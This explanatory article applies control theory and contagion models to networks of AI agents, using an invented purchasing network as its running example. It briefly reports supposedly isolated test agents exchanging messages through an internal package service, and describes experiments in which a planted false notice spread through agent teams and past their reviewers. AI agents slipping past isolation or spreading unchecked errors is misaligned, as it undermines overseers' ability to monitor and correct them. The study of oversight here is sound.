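# Controlling large networks of AI components that share infrastructure and keep changing

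## What the networks consist of and what they share

A network of AI components is a set of separately running programs that each use an AI model and can each alter what the others do. A company might run one program that sorts incoming requests, a dozen that act on them and another that checks the results. Controlling such a network means keeping its behaviour within limits that the responsible people accept, or bringing it back within them before serious harm occurs. This is harder than controlling a single program because the components share services, so a problem in one service can affect many of them at once, and because their models, instructions and stored notes change while the network is running.

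### Agents and instances

Agents are the components that can do the most on their own. Nearly all current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text that takes text as input and generates more text. A model cannot open a file or send an order without surrounding software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian research body Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. It may also pause for a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model particular tools, a memory and access to services.

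The model and the harness run in a loop. The model generates a plan, the harness carries out a step of it, the result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. "Plan" here means output that we would call planning if a person had written it. A program needs this loop to be an agent. One that calls a model once and passes the answer along is a component of the network but not an agent.

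How long the loop runs without a person varies widely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites the study's finding that 68% of production agents executed at most ten steps before a human had to intervene. That share is probably lower now, because models have improved a lot since 2025.

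An agent's specification consists of its model, instructions, tools and permissions. An instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own context, which is the text available to the model for its current task. A company can start fifty instances from one specification. They begin alike but diverge as their contexts fill with different material.

### One request through a purchasing network

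For example, a manufacturer might automate its purchasing with a network of six components: a router, four instances of a single buying agent, and a reviewing agent. It also has a payment tool, an ordinary program that uses no model and transfers money whenever it receives an approved order. All six components send their model calls to one provider through one company account.

The company is invented, but the setting is fairly ordinary. Martin Bufi, an analyst interviewed in TechTarget's *Agentic AI in practice*, said invoice management is among the most common uses for agents and described real deployments as several agents working in sequence or in parallel. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a vendor's guide from October 2026, describes a similar layout in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialist agents, which draw on shared data tools and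 internal knowledge.

Suppose the maintenance team asks for 200 air filters by the end of the month. The router sends the request to the model with a list of categories, gets back "spare parts", and passes the whole request to the second buying agent. That agent's first model call returns a plan to find approved suppliers, get prices and draft an order. The harness opens the supplier list in a shared folder and adds it to the context. After further model calls, the agent asks for prices, and two suppliers answer, one at €9.80 a filter and the other at €11.40. The cheaper supplier cannot deliver in time, so the agent drafts an order with the more expensive one for €2,280. It also adds a line to a notes file that all the buying agents use, recording that the cheaper supplier is slow.

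The reviewing agent then compares the order with the original request, the budget and the supplier list, and approves it. The payment tool sends the money. The whole job might take eight model calls: one from the router, five from the buying agent and two from the reviewing agent.

Reid and colleagues observed that agents in staged systems of this kind usually pass on the full original request when they hand off work, and that often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Agents in the purchasing network also pass on the full request, but two buying agents are active at once when two requests arrive together.

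### Links, drawn and undrawn

A link is any channel through which one component affects another, whether or not anyone intended the effect. It can be a structured message, a passage of ordinary prose, or a file that one component writes and another reads.

On their diagram, the designers of the purchasing network linked the router to each of the four buying agents, and each buying agent to the reviewing agent. That makes eight linked pairs, not counting the connection to the payment tool, because the tool uses no model. The six components form 15 possible pairs, so seven pairs have no line between them.

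The notes file connects six of the seven pairs. Every buying agent reads it and writes to it, so each can affect the others. A week after the filter order, another buying agent may read that the cheaper supplier is slow and pass it over for an unrelated purchase, even though the supplier has since caught up. The last pair, the router and the reviewing agent, share the company's allowance with its model provider. Providers commonly cap how much text one account can process in a minute, so a burst of requests at the router can use up the allowance and leave the reviewing agent waiting. All 15 pairs are now linked, and the designers drew about half of those links.

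The drawn links cover a smaller share of the possible pairs of components as the network grows. With *n* buying agents, there are 2*n* drawn links and (*n* + 2)(*n* + 1)/2 possible pairs. Twenty buying agents therefore give 40 drawn links and 231 pairs, and the notes file alone links 190 of the remaining 191 pairs.

The links depend on a shared substrate of hardware, model servers, networks, storage, and the identity services that establish what each program may do. In the example, the substrate includes the provider's servers, the shared folder, the notes file and the company's login system. Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to cover the substrate as well as the agents on it. Components can communicate through a shared service even when its owner means to keep them apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which supposedly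 isolated test agents exchanged messages through an internal software-package service.

Running the whole network on one provider is realistic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A buyer can therefore choose products from different sellers without noticing that they use the same model. Among customers of the software firm Databricks, 78% of organisations use two or more model families, according to DQ Channels' *Databricks State of AI Agents report signals enterprise shift*. However, any single network within those organisations may still depend on one family.

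### What can change, and who changes it

An update is any change that can alter a component's behaviour, such as new model weights (the numbers set during training), a reworded instruction or a new line in a notes file. Different parties make these changes, and not all of them tell the others.

| What changes | Who can change it | Example in the purchasing network |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, serving software | The model provider | All six components may respond differently after a release, unless the company has fixed an older version |
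| Choice of model, prompts, tools, routing | The deploying company, or the seller of its agent platform | A new instruction makes the buying agents favour nearby suppliers |
| Memory and shared notes | The agents, as they work | A buying agent records that a supplier is slow |

Most companies that deploy AI models do not tune model weights themselves. In Pan and colleagues' study, as reported in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, 70% of production agents used an off-the-shelf model with prompting alone. Companies do, however, commonly replace one model with another. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a production system while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed a few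 weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% found the replacement close to a configuration change. So about a third of all respondents worked at companies where replacing a model in the previous year had required at least a few weeks of extra engineering.

When a company buys its agents from a platform, control is divided further. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, where customers fill in prompt templates and the platform automatically selects the model, always one of OpenAI's. Customers cannot inspect how the model behaves, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use the agent, so a change made by either can have effects the other did not expect.

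Memory is the easiest of these to overlook. A new model version normally has a release date and a new prompt has someone who wrote it, but the remark about the slow supplier has neither. It went into use as soon as the agent saved it, without testing or approval, yet it can redirect the company's spending for months.

### Three governance tiers

Who may set rules for a network depends on whose agents are in it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

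Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The purchasing network is in this tier as long as it deals only with people and conventional software on the suppliers' side. The model provider is a separate company, but this does not change the tier, because Reid and colleagues treat a vendor that runs the model as jointly deploying the same agent, not as adding a second, independent one.

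Federated governance applies when several organisations deploy agents under an agreed framework. The framework includes contractual terms on matters such as liability and disputes, and shared technical systems such as message formats and identity checks. The closest example to the purchasing network is a buying agent that negotiates with a supplier's fulfilment agent under a standing agreement. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set parameters, although the suppliers still negotiate through people. "Organisation" can also mean a division or even a team, so two departments of one company, each with its own agents and interests, may fall into this tier.

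In open environments, the agents have no common framework. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that searches a public directory of agent tools and connects to a product-comparison service it finds there. If the service skews its comparisons or harvests the data passing through it, there is no review board to remove it. The further a network is from singular governance, the more of the available controls are outside the company's reach.

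An organisation seems able to enter a higher tier without choosing to. Reid and colleagues attribute the move to the organisation's own deployment decisions, but their report also describes how a system built to deal with human suppliers or customers gains an independently governed agent when one of them starts using one. In the purchasing network, this would happen if a supplier put an agent in charge of the mailbox that answers price queries. The manufacturer's network would then be federated if a contract covered the supplier's agent, and open if none did. The manufacturer may not find out. For 21 of the 30 products in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the user or third party is dealing with an AI.

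### How common such networks are

Deliberately built networks of agents were still rare in mid-2026, at least among the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted, which included online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. The companies had plenty of agents, but Reid and colleagues had not yet seen any company intentionally connect them across several business functions through explicit protocols. Some did chain components together within one narrow task, usually by having a router pass a query to a specialist. The purchasing network is of this modest type, but it has more agents working at once. The sample was small (Reid and colleagues thank ten people for the consultations), and they call their findings a snapshot.

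Coding is the main exception. Commercial coding agents already start worker agents to do parts of a job in parallel. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the workers are all sessions of Claude, but they can be linked in different ways. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, delegated workers can report only to the session that started them, while members of an "agent team" message one another directly and can share a task list. Teams are experimental and off by default. Parallel workers may also work on the same files. In most arrangements, Anthropic addresses this by giving each worker a separate working copy of the code, but agent teams do not provide one, so the user has to divide the files among the members.

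Agents can also become linked without anyone setting out to build a network. Reid and colleagues point out that assistants working for different employees can work in the same document, calendar or codebase. Two employees who each let an assistant edit a shared planning document have connected two agents, probably without thinking of it that way.

Evidence from about the same time or later is mixed. Between April and June 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at US organisations that were at least piloting agents. Only 15% had reached scaled, orchestrated use of multiple agents; 43% were expanding agents across functions, and 42% were still testing or had a few deployments. Since the survey left out organisations with no agents, the share among all companies must be lower. In November the Russian trade press covered a survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries by Tata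 Consultancy Services, an IT services firm. According to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, the survey found that 9% of companies use agents that can safely coordinate workflows across different enterprise applications, and 10% let agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's approval.

Cognizant's *Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a much higher figure, citing a study with HFS Research in which 73% of surveyed companies said they already ran multi-agent systems. Sampling is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The survey questions probably differed, since a company could count a router that hands a query to one specialist agent as a multi-agent system, while coordination across a company's applications is a much stricter standard. Cognizant, Deloitte and Tata all sell help with building such systems, so none of these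 figures comes from a disinterested party.

Use of multi-agent systems among Databricks customers rose by 327% in four months, according to DQ Channels. This figure doesn't show how many systems are in use, since it could describe growth from ten systems to 43 or from ten thousand to 42,700. Techzine's *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026* adds that the most popular type of agent on the platform was a supervisor that directs others.

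The products are consistent with the lower survey figures. Of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and six supported Agent-to-Agent, a standard for connecting agents to each other. At the end of 2025, then, sellers were equipping agents to use common tools and data, which can link them without anyone planning it, far more often than to communicate directly. Deloitte's respondents expect deliberate links to become more common, with 25% foreseeing agents coordinating across functions at their organisations within two years and 58% within four.

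## Controllability and its limits

In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system over time, a system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. An overseer, the person or team responsible for a network, usually needs less than this. But the main mathematical results on controlling large networks use this standard, and they help distinguish real obstacles to steering a network from apparent ones.

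### Steering a linear network

The simplest case is a network in which every component, or node, responds in proportion to what reaches it. Suppose that one number describes each node's state, such as the length of its queue. With *N* nodes, the states change according to

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*

where *x* lists the *N* states and *x*′ their rates of change. The matrix *A* holds the strength of each link, with a zero wherever there is no link. The list *u* holds the controller's signals, and the matrix *B* records which nodes they enter and how strongly.

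Rudolf Kalman gave the standard test for controllability in the 1960s. Write the matrices *B*, *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on, up to *A*ᴺ⁻¹*B*, side by side. The network is controllable if and only if

rank [*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ᴺ⁻¹*B*] = *N*

which means that the columns of the combined matrix contain *N* independent directions. *B* gives the directions in which the signals push the network at once, *AB* the directions in which they push it after passing along one link, and *A*²*B* after two. If a direction is missing from all of them, no signal can move the network that way, however strong it is.

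A router that feeds two buying agents fails this test if the controller can act only on the router. The signal reaches the router at once and both agents one link later, so the controller can move the three-node system in only two independent directions. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) uses this layout to show that the two downstream states always rise and fall together. The controller therefore cannot lengthen one agent's queue while shortening the other's.

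### Counting driver nodes

Kalman's test requires the exact strength of every link, which nobody has for a large network. In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin avoided this requirement by defining a network as structurally controllable if it passes Kalman's test for at least one choice of non-zero link strengths. A network that passes for one choice passes for almost all of them, so a map of the links is enough. A network fails only if it has a node that no signal can reach, or a group of nodes that receives its input from fewer nodes than the group contains.

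A driver node is one that receives its own independent signal from the controller. The minimum number of drivers is

*N*_D = max(1, *N* − |*M*\*|)

where |*M*\*| is the size of the maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two links start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each link in the set carries control from one node to one other. Every node that such a link does not end at needs a signal of its own.

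Two networks with 1,000 nodes and 999 links each can need very different numbers of drivers. In a directed chain, where each node points at the next, all 999 links belong to the matching, so one driver at the head of the chain is enough. In a network where one hub points at 999 leaves, all the links start at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them. The controller then needs 999 drivers: the hub and all but one of the leaves.

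Size alone is a poor guide to how many drivers a network needs. According to Liu and Barabási, the share of nodes that must be drivers in large random networks falls roughly as *e*^(−*k*/2), where *k* is the average number of links per node, counting both incoming and outgoing links. At eight links per node, this is about 2%, whether the network has a thousand nodes or a million. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), a review of hierarchical organisation, notes that the hardest networks to control are sparse ones whose links are very unevenly distributed.

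In the purchasing network from the previous section, the number of drivers needed depends heavily on which links are included. In the designers' diagram, the router links to four buying agents, and each of them links to the reviewing agent. The maximum matching has two links, so the network needs four drivers. Once the shared notes file is included, every buying agent also affects every other, and a single path runs from the router through all four buying agents to the reviewer. One driver is then enough, so in theory the links missing from the diagram make the network easier to control.

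This result holds for almost all link strengths. Equal strengths are one exception, and they may occur here because the four buying agents are copies of one specification. If the links to and from each buying agent are equally strong, a signal at the router moves all four agents together, and the controller needs three independent signals to set every state separately.

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) raised a more basic objection in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. The driver counts above assume that a node left alone keeps its state forever. Real nodes usually change on their own, as when a queue clears or a chemical breaks down. Mathematically, this gives every node a link to itself. These self-links form a complete matching, so a single signal can control any network, provided it enters at nodes from which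 all the others can be reached.

For the hub with 999 leaves, this means the hub is the only driver needed. It can affect the leaves differently through timing. If one leaf's queue clears in a minute and another's takes an hour, a burst of work followed by a pause leaves the two queues at different lengths. Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one driver is enough "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks and took it as a reason to distrust the whole approach.

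Liu and Barabási replied that internal dynamics help only where they differ between nodes. If every node has identical dynamics, the driver count is the same as if the nodes had no internal dynamics, and the hub needs 999 again. If only some leaves share the same dynamics, the number of independent signals for the hub equals the size of the largest group that does. Ten kinds of leaf in roughly equal numbers would require 100. An AI network made of many instances of a few specifications is probably closer to the identical case, at least until the instances diverge.

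### Possible in principle, unaffordable in practice

Kalman's test shows whether a system is controllable, but not how strong the control signals must be. Control theorists measure this by control energy, the squared size of the signals added up over the control period. It is energy in the ordinary sense only in some physical systems. For a network of AI components, it would represent the number, size and precision of the interventions.

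To move a network from rest to a target state *x*_f, the controller needs at least *x*_fᵀ*W*⁻¹*x*_f of energy. The matrix *W*, the controllability Gramian, measures how strongly the control signals can push the network in each direction over the time available. Moving the network in a direction where they push only weakly takes a lot of energy. Liu and Barabási report that, for a network of *N* nodes, the energy needed for the hardest direction grows as *e*ᴺ with one driver and as *e*^(*N*/*N*_D) with *N*_D drivers. Ignoring constants, a network of 1,000 nodes would need about 10⁴³⁴ with one driver, 10⁴³ with ten and 22,000 with a hundred.

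The long chain that needs only one driver is therefore very hard to control. Each node blurs the signal it receives from the node before it, so the controller must apply very large, precisely timed inputs at the first node to produce a particular state at the last. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) found in *The paradox of controlling complex networks* that chains of more than seven nodes exceeded the limit they set for numerical accuracy. Adding a second input near the middle of a chain cut the energy needed for control by nearly seven orders of magnitude.

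They then tested 18 real networks. With the minimum set of drivers, 15 were practically uncontrollable, meaning that no calculated signal would bring them acceptably close to the target. With extra drivers, 17 of the 18 were controllable. Among their random networks, practical control was least likely in those that needed the fewest drivers according to the matching theory, because fewer drivers leave longer chains between a signal and the nodes it has to reach.

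Overseers should intervene at more places than the theoretical minimum. An overseer who can edit only the router's instructions has some influence over everything downstream, but very little over how the reviewing agent handles a particular order.

### Networks whose links change

The results so far assume fixed links. In *The fundamental advantages of temporal networks*, Li, Cornelius and colleagues (2016) found that changing links can make control easier, even though a signal can travel only along the links that exist at the time. They represented a changing network as a series of snapshots and kept the same drivers throughout. For example, a controller that acts only on the hub of a network with two leaves cannot control the network while both links are active. If the links are active one at a time, the controller can set one leaf, wait for the switch and then set the other.

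In records of face-to-face conversations at a conference, the changing network became controllable after 71 snapshots, or just under 20 hours. A fixed network made by merging snapshots needed 185. Controlling the fixed version also took far more energy, by more than 130 orders of magnitude in a synthetic network and 274 in a network of data exchanges between simulated mobile devices. Ratios this large mostly reflect how impractical the fixed networks were to control. Li and colleagues compare the advantage of changing networks to sailing, where it helps to push on when the wind is favourable and hold back when it is not.

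The controller in these calculations did not choose the changes, but it had to know them in advance to find the lowest-energy signal, which depended on every snapshot. *Control energy scaling in temporal networks* (Li, Cornelius and colleagues, 2017) showed that the first and last snapshots largely determine how the energy scales, though the exact signal still depends on the whole sequence. A controller without a forecast can wait for favourable links, so some of the reduction in energy may remain, but neither paper measured how much.

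Unforeseen changes have less effect on whether a network can be controlled at all. *Strong Structural Controllability of Networks under Time-Invariant and Time-Varying Topological Perturbations* (2019) shows that some networks stay controllable whether or not certain links are present. More generally, a controller can choose new drivers after each change. The algorithm in *Adaptive control of dynamic networks* (Pan, Su and colleagues, 2023) does this without knowing future changes, and keeps as many of the old drivers as it can.

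Across 20 real networks, the algorithm required 19% fewer driver changes on average than a baseline that ignored the previous set of drivers. It halved them in a slowly changing email network, from 811 to 406. In a network of edits to Wikibooks, where successive snapshots shared only about 5% of their links, it reduced them by 1%, and the controller had to replace about four-fifths of the drivers at every step. These figures don't measure energy, but they suggest that an overseer facing rapid, unpredictable change must keep moving to new points of intervention. In an AI network, some of those points may belong to another company.

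An overseer who can decide when links switch is in a much better position. *Tempological Control of Network Dynamics* (2025) describes how to control a network by timing the switches, without sending signals to the nodes. According to its statistical theory, this almost always works in large networks with varied configurations, even if the nodes are nonlinear. The purchasing network's designers could do something similar by choosing which agents receive work and when, but they could not do this with a supplier's agents.

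### Components built on language models

None of these theorems applies directly to a component that runs on a language model. The component's state is mostly text, held in its context and memory, and its response is not proportional to its input. One word can reverse a decision, ten added paragraphs can have no effect, and the same input can produce different outputs.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) avoided the equations by treating a model as a closed box and sampling its behaviour. They first chose something to measure in the output, such as its length. The reachable set is every value of that measure that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting text. A model is controllable on a range of values if it can reach all of them from every starting text. In practice, they required this for only 90% of starting texts and allowed a small margin of error.

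In one experiment, three small open models were asked to write stories at a requested level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the model was told how far it had missed and in which direction. After five rounds, none of the three could cover the whole range. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The corrections often made the models overshoot. Larger Qwen models reached more of the range, but without examples even the largest missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

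Current commercial agents use far more capable models, so these scores probably overstate the difficulty today. The sampling method is still useful, especially for the simpler question of whether outputs are safe or unsafe. If 368 runs from one starting state produce no unsafe output, Cheng and colleagues' bound gives 95% confidence that the probability of an unsafe output is below 1%. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 takes about 369,000 runs. The guarantee covers only the kinds of input that the tester sampled, and it lapses when the model changes.

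Experiments on populations of agents come closer to the driver-node question. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language-model agents settle on a shared convention, and the experimenters then add committed agents that always use a different one. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines the tipping point in such an experiment as the smallest share of committed agents at which the population switches convention in half of the runs.

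The 2024 experiments found tipping points ranging from 2%, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to 67%, with Llama-2-70b-Chat. In a population of 1,000, that range is 20 to 670 drivers. Populations of a third model abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the tipping point also varies with the size of the population and the conventions involved. As with control energy, the effort depends on the direction in which the controller wants to move the network, and a map of the links doesn't show which directions require less effort.

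A controller also has to know the network's state. Observability, the dual of controllability, is the ability to work out that state from measurements over time. If *y* = *Cx* lists the measurements, a linear network is observable when the matrices *C*, *CA*, *CA*², …, *CA*ᴺ⁻¹, stacked vertically, have rank *N*. This is Kalman's test with every link reversed. One sensor at the far end of the 1,000-node chain is enough in principle, while the hub with 999 leaves needs a sensor on every leaf.

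The overseer of a network of AI components can usually record messages and actions. They may also have access to the text in each context, but seldom to the models' internal activity. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this activity as the state of a dynamical system, so that engineers can test the system for controllability and observability. That requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model from a provider normally lacks. In practice, monitoring therefore relies on partial signs of the network's state.

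### Staying safe and being able to stop

Most overseers want to keep the network within a safe set of states they accept, or to be able to stop it, rather than to put every component into an arbitrary state. A hub that broadcasts "halt" to 999 leaves gives the overseer what is needed to stop them all, even though it fails the strict test because it cannot send one leaf up and another down.

Herdability is one formal version of such a weaker aim. A network is herdable if some input can raise every node's state above a threshold. The hub is herdable with a single driver if all its links push in the same direction. *Structural Sign Herdability in Temporally Switching Networks with Fixed Topology* (2025) extends the idea to networks whose link strengths change over time.

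Controllability does not guarantee safety either, because it ensures that the network can reach the target but not that the route is safe. Liu and Barabási report that in linear networks with fewer drivers than nodes, almost every state has some states right next to it that the network can reach only by a long detour. A company correcting a slightly wrong purchasing pattern could pass through a much worse one on the way.

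To keep a network inside a safe set, the overseer needs a response to every disturbance and must deliver it in time. Suppose a mistaken note leads the four buying agents to each place an order of €2,280 every five minutes. If the overseer takes half an hour to react, the agents will have placed 24 orders worth €54,720 in total. That exceeds a budget margin of €50,000, even though the overseer could stop every agent with one command. Stopping them may not return the network to the safe set, because they have already spent the money.

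Engineers of physical systems deal with delay by putting a fast, simple controller beneath a slow, capable one. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) reviews systems that combine language models with machinery, vehicles and power grids, and recommends that the model act only as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits. A conventional controller does the real-time work, and a filter checks each model output before it takes effect. The model's errors then count as disturbances, and if they stay within known bounds, so does the deviation they cause.

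Du and Chan present this reasoning as a design template and say that formal proofs of stability are largely missing. The template also works best where numbers can define the safe set. For example, the payment tool could reject any order above €5,000 without using a model. No numerical limit separates honest suppliers from fraudulent ones, so a filter for fraud would probably need its own language model.

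### Does size make a network uncontrollable?

A common argument holds that a large enough network must escape control whatever its overseers do. It has three premises.

1. If each of *N* components can be either working or faulty, the network has 2ᴺ possible states. For 1,000 components this is about 10³⁰¹.
2. An overseer needs a different response for each disturbance that calls for different treatment.
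3. The number of responses available to a human team does not double with every component added.

It would follow that beyond some size the overseer must fail. The second premise comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, who called it the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under any one response, then a regulator with *R* responses facing *D* disturbances cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 100 disturbances and ten responses, at least ten outcomes remain. A team with 1,000 responses and 10³⁰¹ disturbances would still face at least about 10²⁹⁸ outcomes.

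Ashby's law is sound, but its condition seldom holds for everything an overseer cares about, because many disturbances lead to the same acceptable outcome under the same response. Restarting an agent deals with a corrupted context whatever the corruption was, and a halt command works for every pattern of faults if halting is acceptable. The first premise counts all the combinations of faults, but most of them do not need separate responses.

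The third premise is true of a team working alone, but the team can install regulators that act without it. If each of 1,000 components has a local check that either passes or blocks its output, the checks together can respond in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, as many as there are combinations of faults. The team can then look at totals, such as the number of outputs blocked in the past hour. This assumes that the checks work and that they do not fail together with the components they monitor.

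Hierarchy does not restore full controllability. A network with one component at the top, nine supervisors below it and 110 workers under each supervisor has 1,000 components. Its maximum matching has ten links, so setting every state independently still takes 990 drivers, barely fewer than for the single hub. Hierarchy helps once full control is no longer the aim, because each supervisor can then handle the details of its own group while the top level handles only what passes between groups.

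Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) when dividing a system into parts works. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. His example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions within them. Temperatures even out quickly inside each room and slowly between rooms, so one temperature per room soon describes the building fairly well.

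This arrangement can still fail in a large network if links between groups multiply. Suppose 1,000 components, all linked to one another, form ten groups of 100, with links of strength 1 within groups and 0.01 between them. If all the influences push the same way, a component receives a total influence of 99 from its own group and 9 from the other 900 components. With 10,000 components in groups of the same size and links of the same strength, the outside influence also reaches 99, and the groups no longer behave as separate parts. A large network therefore stays nearly decomposable only if each component's outside links remain few or become weaker as the network grows. A notes file that every agent uses makes this harder because it links each agent to all the others.

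## How an error spreads from one component to others

Contagion is the spread of an error or a behaviour from component to component along links, including the links that let an overseer steer the network. Suppose one buying agent in the purchasing network misreads an email and writes in the shared notes file that a supplier now wants full payment in advance. A second buying agent reads the note and drafts an order on those terms, citing the note as its reason, and the reviewing agent approves it. Both agents relied on the first agent's mistake without misreading anything themselves.

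### Telling contagion from separate failures

Several components can be wrong at once without affecting one another. If each of the four buying agents independently misread 5% of such emails, all four would misread the same email about six times in a million. Components can also fail together because they received the same bad input or depend on the same faulty service, which is a common-cause failure rather than contagion. Identical mistakes in a log are not enough to tell whether the errors were independent, had a common cause, or spread from one component to another.

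Running the task again without the suspect message can show whether an agent got an error from it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this idea in its definition of adoption. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold once the claim was removed from its context. If the second buying agent would have offered advance payment without the note, it did not get the error from the note.

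In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared errors that agents share with errors that only one agent receives. They ran HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, through six kinds of workflow on each of three Qwen models, asking each question with and without an added factual error. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in the agents' shared input, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. Most of the damage from shared errors therefore probably came from agents reading the same error, not from one agent misleading the next.

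### A threshold for spread

The simplest model of contagion comes from epidemiology. In each round, an agent that holds the error passes it to each agent it can send to with probability *b*. It drops the error with probability *d*, perhaps because it rechecks a source or loses the claim from its context. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *b* *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

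where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *j* can send to agent *i* and 0 if it cannot. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the error and kept it. The second is the chance that it was free of the error and at least one other agent passed it on.

While few agents hold the error, this simplifies to

*s*(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − *d*)*I* + *bA*] *s*(*t*)

where *A* is the matrix of links and *I* the identity matrix. The expected number of affected agents eventually changes by a factor of 1 − *d* + *bλ* each round, where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. The error can take hold if this factor is above 1, which means that

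*bλ* > *d*

The largest eigenvalue measures how fast something multiplies as it circulates through the links. In a fully connected network of ten agents, each agent sends to nine others, so *λ* is 9. In a hub-and-spoke network of ten, the hub sends to nine spokes but each spoke sends only to the hub. It takes two steps to multiply by nine, so *λ* is √9, or 3. With *b* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, the two networks behave differently:

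| Ten agents | Largest eigenvalue | *bλ*/*d* | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | The error spreads |
| Hub and spoke | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | The error dies out |

In the fully connected network, the full equation levels off at about a 36% chance that any given agent holds the error in a given round. Agents keep correcting themselves and then picking up the error again.

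With the same *b* and *d*, a fully connected network crosses the threshold when it gains its seventh agent, and a hub-and-spoke network when it gains its 27th. Adding agents can therefore make a network vulnerable even if every agent stays as reliable as before.

An error can do harm before it dies out, for example by causing an agent to make a payment in the first round. If the error starts at the hub of the ten-agent network, the expected number of affected agents first rises from 1 to 1.4 and takes a few rounds to drop below 1 again. If it starts at a spoke, the number falls to 0.6 immediately.

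### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold applies only to errors that can circulate. In the designers' diagram of the purchasing network, every link points forwards, so the network as drawn has no loops and its largest eigenvalue is 0. By the formula, no error can persist in such a network. But an error at the router can still reach the reviewer if each agent passes it on before anyone corrects it. When Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword in a one-way chain of five agents, the codeword reached 92% of them on average.

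For a task that ends after a few steps, it is better to add up the paths that an error can take. Let *W* hold the strength with which each step passes a change on to the next, and let *L* be the number of links in the longest path. The total effect of an error is then its initial effect multiplied by

*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

In the purchasing network, a request crosses two links from the router to the reviewer. If each link passes on 90% of an error, 81% of it reaches the reviewer. Yu and colleagues propose a model, REPA, that works this way, with strengths measured separately for each agent.

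The model also assumes that whatever holds an error drops it with probability *d*, but a line in the notes file stays until somebody deletes it, so the file acts as a node with *d* = 0. A buying agent may recheck the supplier's terms and get one order right, then read the old note again before the next order and repeat the error.

The model also uses the same *b* for every link and the same *d* for every agent, whatever the error is and however it is worded, although experiments show that wording matters a great deal.

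### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with three or four agents in each. LangChain and MetaGPT arranged the agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI around a hub, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a mesh where every agent reads the same conversation. The researchers planted an error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions.

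In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not stop the error from spreading. A reviewer that sees only the other agents' output has little to check such a notice against.

These figures are close to a worst case. An agent is supposed to follow its standing instructions, so the first agent was almost certain to adopt the notice. Each team had only three or four agents, so full adoption meant that the error reached just two or three others. In the mesh frameworks, the agents all read it from the same conversation, so little relaying was needed.

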